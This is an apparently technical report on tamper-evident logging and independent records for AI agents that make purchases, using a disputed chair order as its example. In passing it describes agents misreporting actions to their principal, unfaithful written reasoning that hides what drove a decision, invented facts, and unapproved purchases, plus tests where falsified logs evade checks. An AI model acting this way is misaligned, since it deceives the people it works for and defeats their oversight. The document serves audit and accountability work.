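| Time | The time of each event, and which clock supplied it | A clause that arrives after acceptance may not be part of the deal |

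The log needs separate entries for messages and tool calls because the two can differ. An agent might tell its principal that it is ordering 200 chairs and then submit an order for 20.

The log itself should show the values that define a deal, such as the seller, quantity and price, in readable form. For longer material, Zhao's sample email entries suggest a sensible compromise, showing the recipient's address in plain text and identifying the attachment by its hash. The operator can store the document elsewhere, but must keep it for as long as the log.

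A user's confirmation in the agent's chat window may not be the approval that a firm requires. In another part of Zhao's example, a user confirms an email there and the agent sends it. The firm's policy requires a separate authorization server to issue an approval that names the recipient and the attachment, and that server has no such approval. The click is evidence that someone using that account confirmed something, but it doesn't satisfy the policy. The July text of AIMS also doesn't accept a confirmation in the agent's own interface as sufficient authorization. If a manager had approved the chair purchase, the log should show whether the approval covered the seller's terms or only the $28,400.

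The log has to keep what the agent wrote, because a record of the model and prompt versions isn't enough to replay the negotiation reliably. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Developers can sometimes fix the seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, but OpenTelemetry notes that this only makes the same result more likely.

A detailed log need not take up much space. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day would generate 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. Full messages and saved terms would add to that, but ordinary text takes up little space. Confidentiality is a better reason than storage to limit what the log contains.

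### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness may be able to save it. This text can help show how the agent interpreted an instruction. In the shopping tests by Shimizu and colleagues, agents often bought items when the shopper had wanted them to ask first. A log of actions would show only the purchase, while the reasoning might also show whether the agent overlooked a problem or noticed it and went ahead anyway. In the chair purchase, a line such as "the instruction does not rule out later orders" would suggest that the agent noticed the reorder clause and thought it was allowed to accept it.

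Reasoning saved at the time is better evidence than an explanation the agent gives later. If a firm asks its agent in June why it accepted a contract clause in March, the agent will write a new explanation, perhaps using a different model and without access to the original reasoning.

Even the original text may not be faithful, meaning true to what led to the decision. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers a particular answer. In such tests, models have often followed the hint without mentioning it and given other reasons for their answer. A seller's claim that "most buyers choose the annual plan" could influence a purchasing agent in the same way, without appearing in its written reasoning.

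An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of what it noticed than of what it missed. If the reasoning accurately discusses the reorder clause, the agent must have had information about it. If the clause is never mentioned, the agent may have missed it, or may have taken it into account without writing about it. The agent's interpretation also isn't proof of what the principal wanted. An agent can write that the firm would welcome yearly deliveries when nobody at the firm wanted them. Agents can invent facts in their reasoning, as they do in their messages.

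Current formats record little of an agent's reasoning. Nian and colleagues focus on actions and do not require a record of the model's internal states. Sharif's format has optional fields for a hash of the reasoning, a confidence score and the number of alternatives the agent considered. The sample payment has a confidence score of 0.97 and two alternatives, but without the text of the reasoning, a reader can learn almost nothing from these numbers about how the agent understood its instructions. The draft also doesn't define how to calculate the confidence score.

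The agent's reasoning is worth keeping for large or unusual deals, even though an opponent may ask for it, because it may be the only evidence of how the agent interpreted a vague instruction. The operator should store it separately from the record of actions and note whether it is the model's full text or a summary from the model's provider. It should never be the only record of a limit, an approval or an acceptance.

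### The log of the chair purchase

Suppose the seller's signed order refers to "Supply Terms, version 4", and the duty to reorder every year appears only in clause 12 of those terms. A good log of the March 6 purchase might contain the entries below, with the full text of each message in place of its description.

| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:02 | Session start | Versions of the agent, model and prompt; hashes of the open mandates |
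| 2 | 10:00:09 | Message sent | Request for a price on 200 chairs |
| 3 | 10:01:30 | Message received | Offer at $149 each |
| 4 | 10:01:41 | Message sent | Proposal of $142 each |
| 5 | 10:02:55 | Message received | Signed order for 200 chairs at $142 each, under "Supply Terms, version 4" |
| 6 | 10:02:58 | Tool call | Request for the address of the terms; timed out |
| 7 | 10:03:09 | Tool call, retrying entry 6 | Same address; terms received; hash begins 8c41 |
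| 8 | 10:03:12 | Mandate check | 200 chairs and 2,840,000 cents, against a limit of 3,000,000; passed |
| 9 | 10:03:13 | Human approval | Not required and not requested |
| 10 | 10:03:15 | Acceptance of entry 5 | Order request with its arguments: 200 chairs, $28,400, terms version 4 |
| 11 | 10:03:17 | Receipt | Seller's signed confirmation of the order |

A year later, the seller asks for the second order and produces a file called "Supply Terms, version 4" that includes clause 12. The firm finds a file with the same name that an employee downloaded in February, and it has no clause 12. Anyone can hash both files and compare the results with the full hash in entry 7. If the seller's file matches, the terms the agent received included the reorder duty.

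Suppose entry 7 has no hash and the firm didn't save the page. The log still shows which agent acted, its spending limit, the price, the exact acceptance and when each event happened. But it can't show whether the terms the agent accepted included clause 12. Both files have the right name, and the signed order refers to the terms only by that name, so hashing the order doesn't help. If the firm had a rule that its agent could accept only terms its lawyers had read, the log couldn't show whether the agent had followed it either.

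As the proposition predicts, more entries of the same kind would not help. The parties would need other evidence, such as the seller's history of changes to its website or a public web archive. An auditor who found nothing there could report that the question is undecidable, but a court would still have to rule. The seller would normally have to prove that the clause was part of the deal, so the gap would probably hurt the seller more, unless the court suspected the firm of deleting the hash on purpose.

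Even with the hash in place, entry 7 is stronger evidence if it matches the seller's file, because the firm can hardly dispute its own log. If it matches the firm's file, the seller will ask whether someone at the firm changed the entry after the dispute began.

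## Making later changes to the log detectable

Several methods, most of them decades old, let an outsider check whether someone has changed a log entry, such as the hash of the supply terms in the chair purchase. These methods do not show whether the log is complete.

### Append-only storage

The simplest protection is storage that accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that cryptography can reveal a deletion but never prevent one. Prevention requires a physical medium, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Cloud providers now sell a software equivalent that locks files against changes.

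A lock stops an employee or intruder who can reach the log but can't override the lock. The firm can still copy the log to another disk, change one entry and present the copy as the original. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when an append-only log is kept inside the operator's own systems, everyone else still has to trust the operator.

### A hash chain on four entries

A hash chain makes any copy checkable, wherever it came from. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash before it:

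`h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is entry number i, `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, and `||` joins two pieces of data end to end. The starting value `h_0` can be all zeros. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed mandates, uses essentially this formula for its log.

The table applies it to four entries from the chair purchase. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

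| i | Entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after a change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller's signed order for 200 chairs at $142 each | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Terms received, with a hash beginning 8c41 | 6b90 | f058 |
| 3 | Mandate check passed | d27c | 40ab |
| 4 | Acceptance of 200 chairs for $28,400 | 19e4 | c713 |

Suppose 8c41 is the hash of the seller's file, which includes the reorder clause. A year later, someone at the firm replaces 8c41 with 5e07, the hash of the file without the clause. Anyone who computes `H(a3f1 || e_2)` gets f058, but the log still has 6b90, so the check fails at entry 2. If that person also changes 6b90 to f058, the check fails at entry 3, where the log has d27c and the formula gives 40ab. Removing or swapping entries in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

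The end of the chain is less protected because nothing follows entry 4. Someone could delete that entry, which records the acceptance, and leave a valid chain of three entries. Someone who falsifies an entry can also recalculate the stored hashes until they all match, since hashing requires no secret. A computer could rebuild this chain almost instantly.

### Signatures and disposable keys

If the logging software signs each hash with a private key, an editor without the key can compute f058 but can't produce a valid signature on it. Nian and colleagues put signatures at the top of their scale of evidence integrity, but someone who holds all the keys can still change entry 2, recompute the last three hashes and sign them again, and every check will pass. If the firm signs its own log, the party the seller suspects holds those keys.

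Schneier and Kelsey addressed a different threat, an intruder who takes over the logging machine and finds its key. Their machine uses a new secret key for every entry. It computes each key by hashing the previous one, `A_{j+1} = H(A_j)`, then erases the old key. Nobody can reverse the hash, so an intruder who arrives after entry 4 can't recover the key for entry 2. Cryptographers call such keys forward-secure. The intruder can still write false entries after that, which no logging method can prevent.

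A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, from which it can compute all the others and check the log. The machine could also use these keys to forge any entry. If the firm controls both machines, the method still protects it from intruders, but the seller has little protection against the firm itself. The seller also can't check the log without the secret key, which is why Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) considered such schemes unsuitable for public auditing. The alternatives that used public-key signatures required a lot of computation from both the logger and the verifier.

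### Trusted timestamps

The firm can have an outside service timestamp the log's latest hash. Suppose it does this on March 6, when the hash is 19e4. If the firm alters the log a year later and the latest hash becomes c713, it can't get a March 6 timestamp for c713 unless the service cooperates in the fraud.

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) is an internet standard under which the timestamping service receives only a hash and leaves the customer's name out of the timestamp. The hash reveals nothing about the chairs, but the service also can't detect when a firm gets timestamps for two versions of the same log on the same day. A firm that expected a dispute could keep both versions and later produce the more useful one.

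Timestamps also have a margin of error, which matters when the order of events is disputed. The chair log records the arrival of the terms at 10:03:09 and the acceptance at 10:03:15. If a service accurate to within one second had timestamped each event as it happened, the six-second gap would exceed the combined error of two seconds, and the order would be clear. If the service were accurate only to within five seconds, the combined error would be ten seconds, and the timestamps would not show which event came first unless the service guaranteed their order.

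*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to constrain even a dishonest timestamping service, and is an origin of today's hash chains. Each timestamp includes data from the previous customer's request, so to backdate a document, the service would have to insert the document's hash into timestamps that other customers already hold. The remaining attack is to fabricate a series of false timestamps longer than any challenger would bother to trace.

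### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient when the firm wants to reveal only one entry. To show that entry 2 belongs to a chain ending in 19e4, the firm has to hand over every later entry too, and these may concern other suppliers.

A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each entry separately, then hashing those hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Suppose the four chair entries have hashes L1 to L4. Hashing L1 and L2 together gives P, and hashing L3 and L4 together gives Q. Hashing P and Q together gives the root.

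An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. For entry 2, the firm sends the seller that entry, L1 and Q, but not the other three entries. The seller hashes the entry to get L2, combines it with L1 to get P, and combines P with Q. If the result equals a root the seller already trusts, the entry was in the log when the firm computed that root.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries has 20 levels of pairing, so an inclusion proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares a hash chain with a tree on a log of 80 million events. The hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that an event was in the log, while the tree needed 3 kilobytes.

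A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose the chair log grows from four entries to seven, and the seller kept the root of the first four. The firm sends one hash that covers entries 5 to 7. The seller combines it with the old root and checks that the result matches the new root. If someone had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the firm could not produce a valid proof.

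Other sizes need more hashes. Proving that a log has grown from three entries to seven takes four hashes, according to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, a proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Certificate Transparency uses these proofs in public logs of the certificates that identify websites, so that a site's owner can spot a certificate issued to an impostor.

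A Merkle tree makes checking more efficient and more private, but someone with all the keys can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. The proofs are useful to the seller only if the seller has a root that the firm can no longer change.

### A checkpoint held by someone else

A checkpoint is a signed copy of the log's latest hash or root at a given moment. Suppose the firm's agent sends the seller a signed checkpoint containing 19e4 right after accepting the order. A year later, the firm uses its keys to rebuild a consistent chain around the false entry, but that chain ends in c713. To match the checkpoint, the firm would need a false log that produces 19e4, which is impractical to find with full-length hashes. Without the firm's signature on the checkpoint, the firm could claim that the seller had made up the number.

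The seller therefore needs to keep less than a kilobyte to protect itself against changes to any part of the firm's earlier log. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a mutual version in which each of two machines writes the other's latest hash into its own log. Firms that trade regularly could do this with every order.

A checkpoint only makes changes detectable if they happen after the firm creates it. If someone changes entry 2 at 10:05 and the firm issues a checkpoint at 10:10, the checkpoint covers the false version. The firm could also send one root to the seller and a different one to its auditor, which is known as a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest certificate log could do this, but they leave the solution out of their standard.

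One solution is a witness, an outside service that signs a log's checkpoints. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains, a witness signs a new checkpoint only after checking that it is consistent with the ones it signed before. If the seller and the auditor both require signatures from the same independent witnesses, the firm can't maintain two histories without the witnesses' help.

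### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and public checkpoints in a system for AI agents. The software intercepts each tool call and records the proposed action, any policy checks and human approval, what ran and what changed. It also records the information the agent used, the software versions and any agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

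The recorder writes each event in a fixed format, so that the same event always produces the same hash, and links the events in a chain. In the main setup, it builds a Merkle tree after every 100 events, combines the tree's root with the previous checkpoint and posts the result to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The events stay off the blockchain, and the operator can encrypt them and later release the keys for only a few events.

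To test detection, the researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions for each type of attack. The table shows how many of the ten changes each version of the system caught.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap events | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
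| Present a second version of the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. Ten positions is a small sample, but the results follow mostly from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The simulated editors seem to have left the later hashes unchanged, since recomputing them all would have passed the chain's check. The change in the last row is the closest to what a firm with all its own keys could make, and only the public checkpoints detected it.

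The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event and used 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it triggered a new tree and a signature. Like the delays Aegis added, these are negligible compared with a model's response time. Most of the events were synthetic, but 38 from real coding tasks showed a similar pattern.

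The researchers also measured the computing fees for 100 checkpoints on a test network and projected the cost at assumed prices. With one checkpoint per 100 events, covering 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. A checkpoint every 10 events would raise the lower figure to $22.95. If an agent produces one event per second, the more frequent checkpoints would give someone 10 seconds instead of 100 to alter an event before a checkpoint covered it.

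Many purchasing agents are less busy than that. The chair purchase produced 11 log entries, so with batches of 100, those entries might wait days for a checkpoint while other deals filled the batch. An operator should close the batch after every commitment rather than wait for it to fill. At the projected price, each checkpoint would cost about a fifth of a cent.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, every hash still matches. Zhao proves that seals on a party's own entries can't rule out such an omission. *Mandato* says its auditors can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but its chain and checkpoints can show this only for decisions that entered the log.

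### Blockchain, timestamp service or witnessed log

The argument for a blockchain is that two firms can use it to settle a dispute without first agreeing on whom to trust. Anyone with the entry and its proof can check them against the public checkpoint, even if the operator has gone out of business.

This advantage is limited. A verifier has to know which blockchain account belongs to the firm, because a firm with two accounts could post two histories and reveal only one. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators publish their account in a signed statement, but the seller would need that statement before the dispute. The blockchain holds only hashes, so the parties also need a separate arrangement for storing and disclosing the events. An operator can also delay its checkpoints, and nobody will notice unless someone is monitoring them.

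A timestamp service is simpler and has an established standard. In the EU, a timestamp from a government-approved ("qualified") provider carries a legal presumption of integrity. *Mandato* plans to rely on this presumption for its checkpoints. The main weakness of a timestamp service is that it doesn't show whether the firm timestamped a second version of its log.

Witnessed logs address that weakness, but public witnesses are still at an early stage. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, but its production witness is still under construction. Google warns users not to rely on its development witnesses for any purpose. Public logs can also close. In January, Valsorda (2026) announced in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* that one certificate log had shut down, though its archive remained available. A firm that uses a public log should therefore keep its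 own copies of the checkpoints and proofs.

Exchanging signed checkpoints and having an outside service timestamp them is probably the best choice for two firms that already know each other. The exchange prevents the firm from showing the seller a different version later, and the timestamp proves the checkpoint existed by a certain date. A blockchain or a witnessed log is better suited to a marketplace where thousands of strangers trade through agents and any of them might later need to check a record.

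### Who holds the signing key

Keeping the signing key on the agent's machine is risky because an intruder there could change the log and sign the altered version. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system in which the agent's machine only computes hashes and a separate collector signs them. This helps against intruders, but the operator usually controls the collector too. Seyedkazemi Ardebili admits that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

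An operator can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from several people. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested such a rule for human decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. When the system required keys from two different people, it rejected all 2,000 attempts made with one stolen key. This result is expected from the rule's design, and the rule offers much less protection if one person controls both keys.

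If an operator loses a signing key, anyone with the public key can still check the old signatures, but the operator needs a new key to sign new entries. Losing an encryption key can be much worse. Agent Flight Recorder derives the keys for its encrypted events from one master secret. Without that secret or copies of the derived keys, nobody could read the events, though the hashes would still prove that they existed.

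Operators also routinely replace, or rotate, their keys to limit the damage from a theft they haven't noticed. IPng, for example, plans to rotate its witnesses' keys every year. An operator that rotates its keys should keep every old public key, along with the dates it was in use and evidence of who owned it. The old key can also sign the new one to link them.

Signature methods also need replacing, and NovaFabric's design allows a switch to methods that should withstand quantum computers. Verifiers should decide for themselves which methods to accept, because a verifier that accepts whatever method is specified in a record is only as secure as the weakest method it accepts.

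After a key is stolen, the operator revokes it by publicly declaring it invalid from a certain date. Fernandez's system treats signatures made before that date as valid, with a note that the signer's authority later ended, and rejects any made afterwards. But a thief can backdate a forged record. Adams and colleagues designed their timestamps partly for this problem, since a timestamp can prove that a signature existed before the revocation.

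Suppose a thief copies the firm's key on April 2 and the firm revokes it on April 9. The thief can't have made any signature that an outside service timestamped before April 2. Signatures timestamped between April 2 and April 9 are doubtful, even though they came before the revocation. A firm that regrets a deal might also falsely claim that a thief signed it. If an outside service timestamped the signed acceptance of the chairs on March 6, a thief who copied the key in April can't have signed it.

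## Getting a record the agent's operator did not write

A hash chain can reveal that someone changed the chair log later, but not that the harness wrote a false entry on March 6 or left one out, because the chain protects whatever the harness wrote. Finding such errors requires an independent record, meaning one written by a party that neither the agent nor its operator controls.

### False records with valid hash chains

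*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an outsider can learn from an agent's log alone. The researchers first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, mostly for coding, and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks wrote their own append-only log, and the other thirteen had no append-only log. A language model classified the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for each judgment. A model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16 and also found none with a record that an outsider could check independently. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, so commercial purchasing agents may differ.

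The researchers then added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding assistant, and made Aider write false records. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's check.

Logs can also lose content when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so a similar gap in a purchasing log might not change the deal, but these logs did not show that anything was missing.

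### Careful readers and an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could spot a false log from its contents. They had five frameworks work on 14 coding tasks and gave the logs to three language models and a group of volunteers. With the log, the models identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code.

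They were much worse at judging the log itself. The researchers altered each of 115 logs by removing one item, rewriting one or adding one for something that never happened. The last row of the table shows how an outside ledger did on a later set of logs.

| Who or what checked the log | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
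| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three volunteers per log, by majority | 37% | 10% |
| Outside ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

Claude performed best because it raised few false alarms, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more only because it flagged logs more readily, including two in five of the genuine ones. All three models overestimated the share of their citations that were supported by something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

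Software outside the harness kept the ledger, recording every request to the model and every reply, every program the agent started, and every file that changed. Simple programs then checked the log against the ledger for omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and for inventions or rewrites, which appear only in the log.

Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for this comparison before starting the 84 GPT-5.5 runs behind the result in the table. The comparison detected all 19 additions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It also flagged missing tool calls in 15 of the unaltered logs, but SWE-agent had in fact left those calls out. An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations but is less convincing, because it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine logs until the researchers added exceptions after reading the logs.

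In another test, a model given the rules tried to slip one falsehood into each of 50 logs, in each of two rounds. The original rules caught all 65 falsehoods written in new words but missed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the same log. With a one-line correction made after the first round, the rules caught all 50 attempts in the second. Such copying would be dangerous in a contract log, where someone could place a real "we accept" after a different offer.

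All these tests involved coding tasks of at most seven minutes, not contracts. A coding agent's actions mostly affect one computer, where outside software can record them. A purchase takes effect on the seller's computers, so a ledger of model traffic might show that the agent decided to order 200 chairs, but not that the seller received the order.

Model traffic can also contain false information. In 14 runs, the researchers altered test results before either the model or the log received them, so the model's side of the ledger contained the same false results. The other side of the ledger recorded the code each test program returned to signal success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where it hid a failure. For a purchase, the equivalent would be an outside record of the traffic between the agent and the seller.

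The bigger obstacle is that the ledger is only as trustworthy as whoever runs it. In a contract dispute, that may be the operator the seller accuses of changing it. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, which matched the ledger byte for byte. A seller should find those copies more persuasive than the ledger because the operator can't edit them.

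### Why integrity can't establish completeness

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by Zhao and colleagues, explains which records would settle a claim about an agent. Before anyone reads the records, the claim has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A person approves every external email" specifies almost none of this. An auditor could check a claim that each of the agent's external emails with attachments in March complied with version 3 of a particular policy.

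The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one violation. It is supported if they show that the auditor has a record of every relevant action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

In Zhao's constructed case, a user confirmed one email only in the agent's chat window. The firm's mail gateway, the server that all its external email passes through, recorded the delivery, but the authorization server's log doesn't contain the approval that the policy requires. If that log is complete, this email alone is enough to disprove the claim for the whole of March.

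A valid signature and hash chain do not show that a log is complete. In this case, the agent's log has both and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the account. Checking the three signed entries cannot show which of these happened.

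Zhao proves this by comparing two versions of March. In one, the agent sends three approved emails and logs them all. In the other, it also sends a fourth without approval and doesn't log it. The log contains the same three entries either way, with the same hashes, signatures and checkpoints, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

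The same reasoning applies to a negotiation. If the seller's agent wrote "this is a one-time order" and the seller's log omits the message, every entry in the log can still be accurate. This reasoning also explains why a claim like "we never discussed reorders" is easier to disprove than to support. One authentic message can refute it, but supporting it requires a record of the whole conversation from someone who would have captured any message that contradicted it.

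Zhao's model assumes that the party under audit may omit actions but never invents them, whereas Aider's log accepted 14 invented sentences. If the party can also invent actions, a log it wrote itself is even weaker evidence.

### Receipts from the service the agent calls

The service that receives an agent's request is in a good position to record it, because the agent's operator doesn't control the service. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) bases a protocol called Sello on this idea. The service signs a receipt for each request, encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. In the chair purchase, the owner would be the firm and the service would be the seller's ordering system.

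The service needs the owner's encryption key, and the agent must not be able to substitute another one. Sello therefore includes the owner's public key in the authorization token that the agent presents. The token's issuer signs the whole token, so replacing the key would invalidate the signature. The owner keeps the matching private key. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The service checks the issuer's signature on the token and reads the owner's key from it.
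2. It carries out the request or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt containing an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the request and the response.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key and signs the encrypted package with its own key.
5. It sends the package to a public log built as a Merkle tree, with outside witnesses, and the log returns an inclusion proof.

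Each package has a readable label with the hash of the token, the address of the log and an identifier for the service's key. To find the receipts later, the owner hashes the token and queries the log for every package with that hash. For each package, the owner checks the inclusion proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt.

In Figuera's tests, a receipt was 467 bytes and took the service about half a millisecond to create. It is small because it contains hashes of the request and response instead of their full text, so an owner who wants to use it in a dispute must also keep the originals.

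Figuera acknowledges three limits. If an agent contacts only services that don't issue receipts, the owner can't tell it from an agent that did nothing. The public log may also return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten will pass every check. An owner can reduce that risk by downloading the whole log or having services publish to several logs. Finally, an operator might obtain a second token without the owner's knowledge, and the owner then wouldn't know which hash to look up.

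A service can also sign a false receipt to help the operator. Figuera answers that a real task usually involves several services, so a lone receipt should arouse suspicion. That helps less with a purchase from one seller, where there may be no other service's receipt to compare.

The most serious problem is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera reports that none had adopted Sello as of 2026. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could make settlement depend on them, or customers could pay more to services that issue them.

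Several other projects also produce signed receipts for agents' actions, but most leave the signing key with the operator. The table follows Figuera's descriptions.

| Project | Who signs | Can the operator alone forge the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The agent's platform | Yes |
| Agent Passport System | The agent | Yes, if it controls the agent's key |
| Pipelock | A separate program that the operator runs | Yes |
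| Acta | Whoever runs the software between the agent and the tool | Yes, if the operator runs it |
| AgentROA | The operator's gateway | Yes |
| Attested Intelligence | A portal on the operator's side | Yes |
| Signet | The server the agent calls, which adds its own signature | Not the server's part |
| Sello | The service the agent calls | No |

Figuera's own scorecard lists Signet as having no signatures from the receiving side, which is hard to reconcile with the description of Signet's servers signing their responses. Signet does lack a public log.

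### Who could keep the independent record

Merchants currently seem to give shoppers' agents little signed evidence. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave an agent one shopping task at each of four large merchants: an airline, a resort, a subscription service and a hotel. For every term they could establish, the evidence was the agent's own record of the website. None of the merchants supplied a signed offer before the agent had to decide. The researchers stopped before checkout, so a completed purchase might have produced a signed order or a confirmation email.

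The table compares possible sources of an independent record of the chair purchase. The disputed duty to reorder is in clause 12 of the seller's terms.

| Source | What its record could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The terms it sent and the acceptance it received | It profits from the reorder duty |
| Payment firm | The $28,400 charge, the payee and the time | It has no record of clause 12 |
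| Mail gateway | Emails between the agents, and hashes of attachments | It misses anything the agent downloads from a website |
| Model provider | The text the agent's model read and wrote | It can't show that an order reached the seller |
| Neutral registry | That a record existed by a certain time | It has only what the parties submit |

A mail gateway is a good check on the agent, but whether it counts as independent depends on who is in the dispute. Zhao treats a gateway as independent if a different team at the same firm runs it. This is reasonable when the firm wants to know what its own agent did, or when an outside company operates the agent. It doesn't work for a seller in a dispute with the firm, who would see both the agent's log and the gateway's log as the firm's records.

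If the agent gave its model the seller's terms to read, the model provider's copy could help show whether they included clause 12. But the provider may not have kept the text, and the harness could have altered it before sending it. The provider is also not independent if it operates the agent, as OpenAI does when ChatGPT shops for a user.

If the seller won't sign anything, the firm could use a notary service. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the notary takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent and a website and signs the transcript. The site doesn't have to change anything, and requests typically took less than three times as long as usual. A transcript of the terms download would show which file the seller's site sent, as long as the seller trusts the notary not to help the firm forge one. The operator could still discard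 a transcript that hurt its case.

A neutral registry could store hashes and also decide whether an agent had met its obligation. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a clearing body that would make this decision. The parties would agree beforehand on the weakest kind of evidence it could rely on, and it could not release money on anything weaker. An agent's own account ranks lowest, a signed statement ranks higher, and an outside witness or a third party's receipt ranks higher still. For example, the firm could require seller-signed terms for any order above $20,000. But if nobody saved the terms, the clearing body could conclude only that it had too little evidence to decide.

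### Records signed by both sides

The seller is the only outsider certain to have both the terms and the acceptance, but it is also the firm's opponent. Its signature is most valuable as evidence of facts that hurt its own case. If the seller signed a copy of the terms without clause 12, the firm would need little other evidence. A seller-signed copy that includes clause 12 shows what the seller says it sent, but the seller would still want the firm's signature to prove that the firm received and accepted that version.

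Each side therefore has a reason to want the other's signature, which makes Figuera's incentive problem less severe for contracts than for ordinary requests. However, Sello records only the service's signature.

*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026), an IETF draft, describes an exchange of signatures between two organizations. The requesting organization signs a request that names the other organization, the terms and a period of validity. The other organization checks the requester's identity and its own rules, then signs a record of the checks and the outcome that includes the hash of the request. Finally, each side signs an acknowledgment of the other's record. Older systems for exchanging business documents, such as AS2, also use signed receipts, but these prove only that a message arrived, not what the recipient did about it.

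A refusal is treated like an acceptance, so the firm could prove that the seller rejected its request for a deal without reorders. An acknowledgment means only that a party received the record. If the firm acknowledges a record containing clause 12, it can no longer deny receiving the clause, but it can still deny agreeing to it. The parties should specify which message counts as acceptance.

One side may also fail to sign. Mih's draft distinguishes a request that may never have arrived, one that arrived but wasn't signed in time, and one that the other side explicitly refused to sign. It treats the requester's signed half, published with one of these labels, as evidence that the requester made the attempt. Without proof of delivery, this evidence is weak, because a firm could sign and publish a request it never sent. An outside relay that issues delivery receipts, which the draft makes optional,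 would help. The draft doesn't yet specify a data format for any of the signed records, so two companies couldn't build compatible software from it.

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) addresses the problem of changing terms with the example of an airline whose agent books rooms at three hotels after a flight disruption. Each hotel signs an offer, the airline signs an acceptance, and the hotel signs a confirmation. The acceptance contains the hash of the exact offer, and the confirmation contains the hash of that acceptance, so an acceptance of Monday's offer can't later pass as an acceptance of Tuesday's revision.

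If the airline hears nothing by the deadline, it can't conclude that there is no booking, because the hotel may have sent a confirmation that hasn't arrived yet. In this design, the airline keeps the money reserved until it receives either a confirmation or a signed notice that the hotel has closed the offer. The hotel can issue only one of the two, so the closing notice would later prove that there was no booking.

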